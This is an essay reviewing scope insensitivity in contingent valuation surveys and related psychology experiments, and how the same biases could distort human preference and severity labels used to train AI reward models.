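David Schkade and John Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who reasoned aloud as they answered. They found no significant effect of size, but their test ignored the fact that the three versions were ordered by number of birds. Carson took that order into account and found that willingness to pay rose significantly with the number of birds. His equation implies that people would pay about twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

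### How steeply payments rise

To compare surveys, one needs a measure of how strong the response is. *Scope elasticity* is the percentage change in a valuation for a one percent change in size. If people pay W₁ for a benefit of size Q₁ and W₂ for a benefit of size Q₂, then:

scope elasticity = ln(W₂/W₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

An elasticity of 1 means payments grow in proportion to size, and 0 means they don't change. At 0.5, people pay ten times as much for something a hundred times as large, and at 0.2 they pay two and a half times as much. In the bird study, payments rose by a factor of 1.1 while the number of birds rose by a factor of 100, an elasticity of 0.02.

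Recent papers often use a midpoint version instead:

midpoint elasticity = [(W₂ − W₁) / average of W₁ and W₂] ÷ [(Q₂ − Q₁) / average of Q₁ and Q₂]

The two formulas nearly agree when the sizes are close together but can differ greatly when the sizes are far apart. In a drinking-water survey that Kahneman and colleagues cite, the risk of death rose about 600-fold and the mean payment rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The first formula gives an elasticity of 0.22, and the midpoint formula gives 0.60. A change measured against the midpoint can never exceed 200%, so a 600-fold increase counts almost the same as a 60-fold one. A reader who sees only the 0.60 could easily think that people had responded strongly to the risk.

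Kahneman and colleagues also report that residents of four western states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas there than to protect one. Carson describes another survey about the same number of areas that found a larger increase, from $28.54 for the Selway Bitterroot wilderness alone to $78.90 for all 57. Selway Bitterroot is one of the largest areas, with about a tenth of the total acreage, so the elasticity is 0.44 if size is measured in acres but 0.25 if it is measured by the number of areas. A British survey on road safety found that people would pay 29% more to prevent three times as many injuries.

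Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed a more careful survey about oil spills in the Lofoten islands of Arctic Norway. Each of 1,400 people in a national web panel read about one of four spills, with a map and a table of the damage to birds, seals, coastline and seafood. They then voted for or against a stated rise in their annual taxes to prevent it. After excluding about a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons they gave for their votes, the researchers estimated that households would pay 1,086 Norwegian kroner to prevent the smallest spill, 1,418 and 1,639 for the next two, and 1,869 for the largest. The estimates rise with each larger spill, but only those for the smallest and largest are clearly different statistically. With size measured in kilometres of soiled coast, the midpoint elasticity was 0.27 between those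 two spills and 0.18 averaged over all pairs. When the researchers used a statistical method with weaker assumptions about how payments are distributed, the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills was only 0.08.

The strongest response to size comes from *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025). Participants at a London laboratory viewed the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes, either through a virtual reality headset or in a video on a tablet. At the end, a satellite view zoomed out to show one programme protecting 20% of the forest and another protecting 50%. After exclusions, 246 people remained, about two thirds of them students. The video group offered £6.27 for the smaller programme and £10.49 for the larger, while the headset group offered £7.20 and £12.76. Chung reports midpoint elasticities of 0.576 for video and 0.588 for virtual reality, though the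 raw means give 0.59 and 0.65. Every participant valued both programmes, which is an easier test of scope sensitivity than showing each person only one.

| Survey | Size ratio | Payment ratio | Midpoint elasticity | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 57 wilderness areas or one | 57 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 57 areas or Selway Bitterroot, by acreage | about 10 | 2.76 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
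| Road injuries | 3 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Drinking water | about 600 | 4.03 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Arctic oil spill, smallest and largest | over 50 | 1.72 | 0.27 | under 0.14 |
| Amazon, video | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Amazon, virtual reality | 2.5 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

(The Arctic size ratio follows from the reported payments and midpoint elasticity. The other elasticities follow from the payments and sizes given above.)

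The amount people said they would pay changed more when the area of protected rainforest increased 2.5-fold than when the number of birds increased a hundredfold. People in these surveys sometimes don't seem to notice that one benefit is larger than another. When they do, they seem much less sensitive to how much larger it is.

Half of Chung's participants could make real donations to the conservation charity WWF, and they gave only about a fifth as much as the others said they would. But the ratio between donations to the larger and smaller programmes changed little. The larger programme drew 57% more than the smaller one in real donations after the video and 73% more after virtual reality, compared with 70% and 78% in hypothetical donations. This is encouraging for preference data, because scaling every amount by the same factor preserves their relative sizes.

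### Passing the test and responding enough

Counts of how many surveys pass vary a lot. Carson lists more than 30 studies published since the mid-1980s in which separate groups gave significantly different answers, including 19 about goods with large nonuse values, and finds only a handful of clear failures. A 2017 review that Chung cites found that 27 of 59 studies of nonuse values failed. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, reports that in a 2012 review by three critics of the method, little more than a third of studies passed.

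Part of the disagreement is about how to classify studies. Carson's list includes any study with an effect significant at the lenient 10% level. The 2012 review put studies with both significant and insignificant results in a separate "mixed" class. Whitehead, whose own papers were in that review, recalls running one analysis in several ways, only some of which showed a significant response to size. A journal referee called the extra analyses nonsense, so the published version reported a single result, and the reviewers counted it as a pass. Another of Whitehead's papers kept its extra analyses and was classed as mixed. Reporting like this makes the share of passes hard to interpret in either direction.

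The more serious disagreement is over what passing the test proves. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow listed faults that would make a survey's findings unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Many researchers took this to mean that the difference between groups had to be statistically significant. But as Lopes and Kipperberg point out, the panel explained a year later that it was worried about surveys that were "implausibly unresponsive", and that a purely statistical definition "depends (foolishly) on the sample size". With enough respondents, even the extra $8 in the bird study would be statistically significant.

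In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found that the vast majority of studies provide no standard for judging whether the response to size is large enough. They could judge only three studies and found the response inadequate in all three, including one from 2009 that had passed the usual test.

They favour a stricter check, the *adding-up test*. Suppose one group prices a programme that saves 2,000 birds. A second group learns that those birds are already safe and prices a programme that saves another 18,000. A third group prices all 20,000 together. The first two groups' average prices should add up to the third's, apart from a small effect of having already spent some money.

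Unlike an ordinary scope test, this test can show whether people are ignoring the number of birds or care very little about additional ones. In the bird study, people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $78 for 20,000. If they really do care very little about birds beyond the first 2,000, people asked only about the other 18,000 should offer almost nothing. If that group also offered $80, the same 20,000 birds would be valued at $160 in two parts but $78 together. The bird study had no such group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

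Defenders of contingent valuation object to the adding-up test. Carson argues that it depends on strong assumptions about people's preferences, and cites work showing that the sums need not match under other standard assumptions. The test is also difficult in practice because the second group has to imagine having already paid for something it hasn't paid for. Kahneman and colleagues would be very surprised if survey answers reliably passed the test.

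Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who carried out the 2009 study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread its scenarios. They think it belongs with the majority of studies whose adequacy nobody can judge by these criteria. If they are right, the critics lose their most striking example, a survey that passed the usual test and still fell short. But the defenders don't gain a study showing a strong enough response by the same criteria, and the two remaining studies both fail.

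The answers also failed a later adding-up test, which Desvousges, Mathews and Train published in 2015. Whitehead criticized the quality of the data. He then admitted to a statistical error of his own, but argued that with the correct method the uncertainty is so wide that the sum of the parts falls within the range for the whole. He may be right, but a test too imprecise to detect a failure is weak evidence that the answers add up. Both sides also had a stake in the outcome. Whitehead says that BP paid for the work by critics of these surveys after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, and he had consulted for the State of Florida on the damages from that spill.

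Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposes using scope elasticity to judge studies by economic as well as statistical significance. This seems a better basis for comparison, although researchers haven't agreed on how high the elasticity should be. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, Whitehead accepts any elasticity that is reliably above zero, which makes the test depend on statistical significance again. Other researchers have suggested thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5. The drinking-water survey's elasticity would be above 0.5 under the midpoint formula, but only just above 0.2 under the other formula.

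### What could justify a weak response

The usual economic assumptions about preferences allow any elasticity between 0 and 1, so a value below 1 need not be a mistake. Each survey's value should be judged by whether there is a believable reason for it.

The most obvious reason is diminishing value. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a survey about habitat for giant pandas in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. That makes sense if 200 hectares are enough for the pandas. The same argument is harder to apply to the bird study. Taken at face value, the answers mean that the average household would pay 4 cents for each of the first 2,000 birds and about a thousandth of that for each of the next 198,000. But all 200,000 are only about 2% of the birds on the route, so saving the first 2,000 would not secure the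 flock's future.

Valuing each additional unit less is even harder to defend when each unit is a different person, because the hundredth poisoned child is as badly off as the first. But Kahneman and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a tenfold change in the number of lives saved had no effect on how much people would pay.

Substitutes and budgets might also explain why people will pay little more for a larger benefit. Someone may care less about a second clean lake if the first is good enough for swimming, and nobody can pay without limit. Kahneman and colleagues are sceptical of both explanations. They argue that the sums are too small for income to matter much, and that reminding people of substitutes hardly changes their answers. They also doubt that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy the public's whole demand for clean lakes. The case for budgets is somewhat stronger,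 because a household may have little money left after rent, food and other commitments. In the Arctic data, though, taking income into account lowered the midpoint elasticity slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23. If budgets were the problem, the elasticity should have risen.

Disbelief is a better explanation for why people sometimes offer less for a larger benefit. They may doubt that a very large programme would work, or that a very large disaster would happen. Carson describes a survey in which people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they found complete preservation implausible. The second Exxon experiment may have had a similar problem. In both versions, response centres would prevent 90% of the damage from small oil spills, and the larger version added centres that would prevent 75% of the damage from big spills. The mean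 payment was $144 for small spills alone and $95 for all spills. Carson thinks the lower success rate for big spills confused the comparison.

Lopes and Kipperberg could measure the effect of disbelief because they had asked respondents how likely each size of spill was. Adjusting for those beliefs raised the midpoint elasticity between the smallest and largest spills from 0.27 to 0.41. Disbelief therefore explained a good part of the weak response in that survey, but even after the adjustment, payments rose much less than in proportion to the damage.

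### What carries over to ratings of AI answers

Many features of these surveys are absent from AI feedback. A rater comparing two answers pays no tax, has no household budget to protect, and has no reason to answer zero in protest because an oil company should be paying. Respondents would also never see or use many of the goods in the surveys. Lopes and Kipperberg cite evidence that people who use an environmental good, and so know it better, respond more to its size. A nurse rating answers about doses may likewise respond more to size than Atlanta shoppers did when asked about oil ponds in another part of the country.

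Raters, like survey respondents, often judge an outcome without a larger or smaller one to compare it with. If they put a price on avoiding errors, with the elasticity of 0.56 from the Amazon video, they would price an error that harmed 500 patients at about 32 times one that harmed a single patient. With the drinking-water figure of 0.22, the ratio would be about four, and with the bird study's 0.02, only about 1.1. A model trained on such prices would learn too small a difference between a mistake in one prescription and the same mistake in a hospital's guidelines.

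The surveys give stronger evidence that people respond to differences in kind. Carson lists average payments ranging from $0.65 for a plan that would let Florida anglers catch more pompano to $5,000 for a rheumatoid arthritis treatment. Similarly, raters would probably pay much more to avoid a dangerous dose than a misspelled word. Their valuations are more likely to go wrong when two errors are of the same kind and differ only in how many people they affect.

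Asking people for a choice instead of a number doesn't necessarily make their answers more sensitive to size. In the oil-spill experiment, Desvousges and colleagues also asked separate groups whether they would pay a stated sum, yes or no. These groups didn't value the larger programme more either. The format did change the amounts, since 34% agreed to pay $1,000 when the questionnaire named that sum, but only 3% of those who wrote in their own figure gave $1,000 or more.

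A choice between two AI answers can also hide a failure to respond to size. Suppose a town official asks a chatbot how to disinfect a water tank, and one of the two answers is much clearer but leaves out a safety step. If the tank serves one house, a rater might reasonably accept the small risk for clearer instructions, but should be much less willing to accept it if the tank serves a thousand. A rater who ignores the number of houses will choose the same answer both times, and neither label will show the mistake.

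## Choosing what raters see side by side

A rater who makes the same choice whether a water tank serves one house or a thousand may have read the number but not used it. Psychology experiments suggest that people can give a number more or less weight depending on what else they see while judging, and a developer controls what raters see.

### Judging by a typical case

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people often judge a group by imagining one typical member and reacting to that, which they call *judgment by prototype*. Someone who reads about waterfowl dying in oil ponds probably pictures one exhausted bird, soaked in black oil and unable to escape. That picture is as upsetting for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so if it determines how much the person would pay to save them, the amount will hardly change. The result is *extension neglect*, in which the size of a group has little or no effect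 on the judgment unless something draws attention to it.

The same thing happens when no money is involved. People who have held a hand in cold water, listened to loud noise or gone through a painful medical procedure judge the whole episode mostly by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a period of diminishing pain to the end can even make an episode seem less unpleasant, even though it increases the total pain. Tight budgets and doubts about a programme might explain why survey respondents ignore the number of birds, but they can't explain why people give duration so little weight. These findings support the same account of the bird survey only by analogy, since nobody measured what the shoppers in Atlanta were picturing.

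A list of unlike things has no typical member, so people tend to judge it by its most important item, according to evidence Kahneman and colleagues cite. If raters do the same, an answer with two different dangerous errors will seem barely worse than an answer with only the more dangerous one.

People do use size when it is easy to notice and to recognise as large or small, but they seem to combine it with other information in the wrong way. Kahneman and Ritov told people about population declines, such as a 50% fall in the dolphins in a coastal preserve, and varied both the species and the size of the decline. Some people rated how important the problem was, and others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would redirect to that species. On both measures, a steeper decline added about the same amount for a popular species as for an unpopular one. People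 appear to treat the duration of a medical procedure similarly, as one more feature to weigh, reasoning that the procedure "is quite painful, but it is short".

Total harm is the harm to each reader multiplied by the number of readers. Suppose a misspelling does 1 unit of harm to each reader and a dosing error does 100. If a thousand people read each answer, the totals are 1,000 and 100,000. A rater who instead adds a flat 50 units for "many readers" gets 51 and 150. The misspelling now seems about fifty times as bad as it did with one reader, and the dosing error only 1.5 times as bad.

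People in the species study may instead have multiplied correctly and then answered on a compressed scale. This would also produce an additive pattern, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It could easily explain the importance ratings. It fits the dollar contributions less well, although the $40 limit left little room for large differences. Additive severity ratings in any dataset are ambiguous in the same way.

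### Feeling and calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. When people go by feeling, they respond to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is, whereas their valuations rise more steadily with the amount when they calculate.

*System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* (Schley, de Langhe and Long, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants said what they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. Beforehand, some had reported their feelings about several emotionally charged topics, while others had solved a few numerical problems. The number of CDs made less difference to those who had reported their feelings. Neither exercise had anything to do with the CDs, so the way people were thinking apparently carried over to how they valued them.

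The effect may be real but small. The *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and classes the outcome as mixed. They repeated a different experiment, which compared music books with cash. As in the original, the reward's monetary value mattered less when the reward was music books, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2% in the original. Schley and colleagues also list seven papers that report similar results with other materials and methods. On this evidence, giving raters some arithmetic before a session seems unlikely to change much.

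*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* (Pham et al., 2015) proposes that feelings respond weakly to size because they reflect the order of things but not the distances between them. Participants preferred to rank foods when judging taste, but preferred a seven-point scale when judging the same kind of foods by ease of preparation, which stirs less feeling. If this is right, some judgments are already ordinal before a rater records them.

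### Judged apart, judged together

*Separate evaluation* means judging each option without seeing the others, and *joint evaluation* means judging them side by side. *When Is More Better?* (Hsee, Rottenstreich and Xiao, 2005) lists separate evaluation as a cause of insensitivity to size, along with quantities that are hard to judge on their own and reliance on feeling.

When people evaluate options separately, more can even seem worse. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked people about two dinnerware sets, one with 24 intact pieces and the other with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, but those who saw both preferred the larger one. People judging a single set can tell that broken pieces are bad, but few know whether 24 pieces is a lot.

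Kahneman and colleagues found a reversal with much higher stakes in an experiment on punitive damages, which a court makes a defendant pay as punishment, on top of compensating the victim. They recruited 114 people eligible for jury service and used two cases. In one, a child was seriously hurt because of a flawed safety cap. In the other, a business committed fraud. Some participants set damages in only one case, and others set them in both.

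| Median punitive award | Child's injury | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Judged apart | $2 million | $5 million |
| Judged together | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

The injury award went from two fifths of the fraud award to five times the fraud award. Among people who judged both cases, 75% gave the larger award for the injury.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons that come to mind. People call an eagle large because they compare it with other birds, and they call a subcompact car small because they compare it with other cars. In the same way, a fraud judged alone seems serious compared with other frauds, and an injury judged alone seems serious compared with other injuries. Nothing reminds the person that injuring a child is usually worse than cheating a business. Adjectives such as "large" are supposed to depend on context, but dollar amounts are not, so the change in awards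 suggests that the person's reaction itself changed.

The two cases in the experiment also differed in compensation. Participants were told that the injured child had already received $500,000 and the victims of the fraud $10 million. A large figure like that can raise the punitive award, especially when a person has little else to go by. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) reports a larger study that set compensation at $500,000 in every case. In it, 1,035 people judged one case alone and then a second case, which they had to compare with the first. Averaged over three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury first and alone, and $2.25 million when they judged it beside a financial case. The awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly. So comparison more than doubled the punishment for causing an injury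 even with equal compensation, but the $10 million probably contributed to the collapse of the fraud award in the smaller experiment.

Public causes show the same pattern. At a San Francisco science museum, 100 visitors rated the importance of two problems from 0 to 6: damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing, and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. When a problem came first, the reefs scored 3.78 and the cancer 3.24. When it came second and visitors had to consider both, the reefs scored 3.62 and the cancer 4.26.

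Kahneman and Ritov earlier compared stated payments with choices, using seven pairs that each contained an ecological problem and a public health problem. One group said what they would pay towards solving each of 12 to 14 problems. Of those who named different amounts for the two problems in a pair, 41% on average offered more for health. Another group chose which of the two projects to give up for now because of a tight budget, and 66% of their choices kept the health project. The difference was statistically significant in every pair. In five other pairs, which each contained two problems of the same kind, payments and choices largely agreed.

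The people who stated payments saw both problems in the same questionnaire, with instructions to consider each one independently. They had recently read about the health problem, but that was evidently not enough to make them compare the ecological problem with it.

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that choices may be a better guide than judgments of single issues, because people who consider more information in a broader context are likely to be more consistent. This argument is persuasive for the injured child but less so for the reefs, since someone could reasonably hold that an ecosystem matters more than a small rise in a rare cancer. The reversal shows that at least one method fails to reveal a settled ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking is correct.

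These experiments also concern *kinds* of harm. None varied how many children a faulty cap had hurt, and the difference in kind may have led people to overlook differences in amount. When people judged the two cases together, the fraud received a fifth as much punishment as the faulty cap, even though its victims had received 20 times as much compensation. The evidence that comparison helps with numbers comes from experiments on samples, base rates and painful episodes, where people take some account of size when they see it change from one trial to the next. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the difference between 20,000 birds and 200,000 makes little impression unless people see the two numbers together.

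### What a rater of AI answers compares

In the usual preference task, a rater judges answers to the same prompt jointly but judges different prompts separately. The medicine pair appears on one screen and the novel pair on another, perhaps an hour later or to a different rater. If people treat AI answers as they treat lawsuits and environmental problems, they are most likely to neglect differences in stakes between prompts, which also can't be inferred from choices within a prompt.

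Raters who simply choose between two answers to the same prompt don't have to compare prompts. The neglect would matter when a developer asks them how severe an error is, how much better an answer is or what someone would pay for it, and then compares these ratings across prompts. Raters may call both a summary error and a dosing error "severe" because they judge each against other errors of its kind. Sending medical prompts to nurses and literary ones to editors would make this worse, since neither group would see the other's errors.

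Showing two answers to the same prompt side by side could instead exaggerate the difference between them. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side mispredict how they will feel about the one they end up with, because by then they have nothing to compare it with. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results. Chatbot users usually see one answer, so a rater comparing two might care about a slightly smoother sentence that no user would miss.

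All of this is an inference from surveys and mock juries, whose participants were not rating AI answers. A fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers would write one prompt asking for a child's dose of medicine and another asking for a dosing sheet for a school with a thousand pupils, then put the same tenfold error in an answer to each. One group of raters would see only the first case and say how much they would pay to prevent the error. A second group would see only the school case, and a third would see both. If the first two groups offer similar amounts but the third offers far more to correct the school's sheet, rating the cases separately hides the difference. If the gap between the first two groups is as large as the gap between the third group's two amounts, the inference is wrong, at least for errors like these. Asking all the raters afterwards how many children the error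 could affect would show whether they overlooked the number or read it and ignored it.

A second experiment could vary the other prompts in a rater's queue. Half the raters would see the dosing error among twenty medical questions, and the other half among twenty requests for book summaries. If raters judge each error against others of its kind, both groups should rate the dosing error about equally severe. If they compare it with whatever they have just seen, the group that sees it among book summaries should rate it as more severe. In that case, severity labels from queues with different mixes of prompts would not be comparable.

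### Displays that make size visible

The most direct remedy is to put errors from two prompts on the same screen. Raters could see each error with a sentence on what it might cause, be told that the developer has time to correct only one before release, and choose which. This copies the budget choice that Kahneman and Ritov used. The result would still be ordinal. Sunstein and colleagues expect people to agree less when comparing harms of different kinds than harms of the same kind, so these comparisons would probably need more raters than ordinary ones.

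Visual aids may help people take the size of small risks into account. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Separate groups saw a linear scale, a logarithmic scale, an array of 25,000 dots or no visual aid. Payments responded to the size of the reduction in all three groups with an aid, but not in the group without one. With the logarithmic scale and the dots, payments were also consistent with being proportional to the reduction, a much better result than in most of the surveys on wildlife and pollution. That is weak evidence of proportionality when estimates are imprecise, however, and the result doesn't always carry over to other surveys. In one on surviving a cardiac arrest outside hospital, neither an array of dots nor a comparison with communities of different sizes made people pay more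 for a larger reduction in risk, and with the dots they offered less.

Developers could also show raters the estimated consequences of both errors for every 10,000 people who read the answer, such as three children needing hospital treatment in one case and each reader losing half a second in the other. The lost time adds up to about 83 minutes, which is easier to weigh against three hospital stays than "a misspelled word" is. Raters would no longer have to guess what users might do with an answer, the kind of speculation that led Ouyang and colleagues to drop their question about harm. But someone has to produce the estimates, and if they are wrong, every rater will repeat the mistake. Raters would only decide how many lost minutes are as bad as one child in hospital.

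Any display that helps people judge the size of an outcome can also influence their answers. Sunstein and colleagues considered showing juries cases from other categories but rejected the idea, arguing that any small set of cases would be arbitrary and that it would be easy to pick comparisons that push an award up or down. A developer could accidentally skew ratings in the same way by always showing medical errors beside trivial ones.

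The spacing of the examples also affects how people value them. Schley and colleagues asked 538 people what they would pay for three sizes of pizza. When the sizes were 10, 12 and 18 inches, the middle pizza was a quarter of the way from the smallest to the largest, but people placed its value 37% of the way. When the sizes were 10, 16 and 18 inches, the middle pizza was three quarters of the way, and people placed its value at 59%. Both values were closer to halfway than the sizes were, as if people also counted the pizza's rank. Labelling the pizzas small, medium and large, or numbering them, moved the values even closer to halfway, to 41% and 52%. Labels such as "minor", "major" and "critical" might have the same effect on how raters judge errors.

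Schley and colleagues describe such judgments with a formula from the 1960s. It places each item between 0, for the smallest on display, and 1, for the largest:

position = (1 − *w*) × (rank − 1)/(*N* − 1) + *w* × (size − smallest)/(largest − smallest)

Here *N* is the number of items, ranks start from the smallest item, and *w* is the weight people give to actual distances instead of rank. In two of the experiments, estimates of *w* ranged from about 0.24 to 0.72. People relied more on rank under time pressure and when the options also differed in other ways. Both conditions are common in annotation work.

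Suppose that *w* is 0.5 and a rater sees three errors, which would harm 1, 10 and 1,000 patients. The formula puts the error that harms 10 patients about 25% of the way up the scale, although in numbers of patients it is only 0.9% of the way. If the developer adds errors that harm 100 and 500 patients, the same error falls to 13%, even though it still harms 10 patients. The formula was fitted to pizzas, coffees and apartments whose sizes differed by at most a factor of two, so this example goes beyond the data, but it shows how the choice of examples could affect the labels. Schley and colleagues also rescaled each person's payments to run from 0 to 1, so their results can't show whether people valued the largest item enough compared with the smallest.

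Kahneman and colleagues say that comparison is more likely to help if the context is truly broad and impartially selected. This is easier with a dataset than in a courtroom, where one jury decides one case, because a developer can draw the comparison errors at random from all prompts and show different raters the same dosing error next to different ones. If raters give it about the same severity each time, the label probably reflects the error itself. If their ratings vary widely, averaging over many random comparisons reduces the influence of any one of them, although the average still depends on which prompts are in the dataset. Developers should also vary which error comes first, since the ranking of the reefs and the cancer reversed when the order changed, and record what raters saw when they gave each label so that others can check.

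## Checking existing annotations for severity and strength

Many developers use labels that someone else collected, so they can't change what the raters saw, but they can check how much information the labels contain about stakes. In some datasets, raters graded how much better the winning answer was, or how severe the harm from an answer would be. These grades often measure something other than the magnitude of outcomes, even though they appear to capture it.

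### What raters mean by "much better"

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of graded labels from Nvidia. Three to five people compared each pair of answers and rated one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The researchers recorded these grades as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the first answer was preferred. Raters could not declare a tie but could mark both answers as invalid.

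Under the instructions, raters were to consider first whether an answer followed the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They were to choose "much better" if only one answer was correct, if only one followed the instructions, or if the two differed greatly in readability and formatting. In the example for this grade, the prompt was for a list with lower-case letters. The losing answer used capitals and also got some facts about respiration wrong.

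These instructions don't cover what might happen to someone who relies on an answer. A rater who follows them should give the top grade when comparing the right dose with a tenfold overdose, and also when comparing a right answer with a wrong one in a pub quiz. The grade measures how much the answers differ in quality, so it can be accurate and still contain no information about stakes.

The option to mark both answers as invalid can also hide how much is at stake. If one answer recommends twice the right dose and the other twenty times, neither is correct, so a rater should mark both as invalid. The researchers left such judgments out of the data, although which of these two answers is followed could determine whether a child survives.

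About 33% of pairs ended up with one answer graded "slightly better" and 45% with one graded "better" or "much better". The remaining 22% averaged roughly zero because raters disagreed. The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores. This is weaker support than it looks, because raters scored both answers for helpfulness just before comparing them.

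### How far a few grades can stretch

Recording the grades as 1, 2 and 3 implies that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better". The raters were not instructed to use that ratio, and the wording gives no reason to expect equal steps between grades. The common five-point scale, which runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", has only two strengths of preference, so the same numbering gives a ratio of at most two to one.

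Scope elasticity shows how severe this limit is. Suppose the stakes in a dataset vary by a factor of 1,000 and raters use the grades perfectly, giving 1 to the lowest stakes and 3 to the highest. The elasticity is still only ln 3 / ln 1,000, or 0.16. With two strengths, it is 0.10.

A developer could instead treat the grades as steps on a logarithmic scale. For three grades to cover a thousandfold range, each step would have to multiply the stakes by about 32. With five grades of strength, each step would be a factor of about 5.6. This could work if raters knew the multiplier, but few people would take "better" to mean 32 times as important as "slightly better". On the three-grade scale, two errors with the same grade could still differ by a factor of 30, and the top grade has no upper limit.

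Combining several raters' grades can weaken the strongest ones further. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose three of four raters overlook the misplaced decimal point and slightly prefer the overdose because its tone is friendlier. The fourth checks the dose and gives the safe answer the top grade. The method would discard the fourth grade as an outlier and record a slight preference for the overdose. For most pairs this is a sensible way to remove careless judgments, but when an error is hard to spot, it can also remove the grade of the only rater who noticed it.

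The researchers then dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% that averaged zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because removing disagreements raises agreement, the lower figure is a better measure of how reliably people use the grades.

Other filters can have similar effects. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains an initial reward model and then keeps only the pairs to which that model gives large score gaps. This improved the final reward models, but it would also remove a pair containing a dosing error that the initial model had missed. Anyone checking a dataset should therefore look for the raw grades and find out which pairs the developer removed.

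### Asking the same person twice

Raters may also grade the same pair differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of this. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and used the five-point scale to compare two new answers to each, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

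| First judgment | Same side three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68%) |

A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Strong preferences seem more stable than weak ones, but the sample is small, and a rough 95% range for the difference runs from −7 to 37 percentage points. The test also checked only which side people chose, so it doesn't show whether they would grade the strength of their preference the same way again.

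The figures allow a rough estimate of how far apart the two grades are. Suppose every change was a reversal and every pair with the same grade had the same choice probability P. Two judgments of a pair would then agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². Solving for P gives 71% for "slightly better" and 85% for "much better", which correspond to Bradley-Terry score gaps of 0.9 and 1.7. On this estimate, "much better" is about twice as strong as "slightly better", which is consistent with coding them as 1 and 2. But these gaps are measured relative to the noise in the choices, and the preferences were about personal details in an answer, with nobody's safety at stake.

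The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 of 821 judgments labeled "much better". These labels are probably cleaner, but they all have the same strength.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor check for this kind of noise. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models on the results. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

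Randomly reversed labels shrink large score gaps the most. If 30% of labels are reversed, a pair that raters would split 99 to 1 appears to split about 70 to 30, and its score gap falls from 4.6 to 0.83. A pair that they would split 73 to 27 appears to split 59 to 41, and its gap falls from 1 to 0.37. A reward model could still rank both pairs correctly, but the first gap is now only 2.2 times the second, down from 4.6 times.

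### How people grade harm

Severity ratings might be closer to stakes than quality ratings are. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. Each person rated how upsetting 33 of them were on a five-point scale. Participants also typed in how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

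On the five-point scale, Americans gave images of child exploitation an average of 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio between the amounts they typed in was almost 15. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale hides how quickly severity grows towards the top of the ranking.

That is probably right, but neither ratio is reliable. The first depends on numbering the scale from 1 to 5, and would rise to 2.5 if the scale ran from 0 to 4. The second depends on how the researchers processed the amounts. They capped the top 5%, because some people had entered figures as high as 10¹⁷, and then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. This gives the same range to someone whose amounts ran from $100 to $200 and someone whose amounts ran from nothing to $1 million. The questions also differed, since one was about how upsetting a post is and the other about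 how large a fine it deserves.

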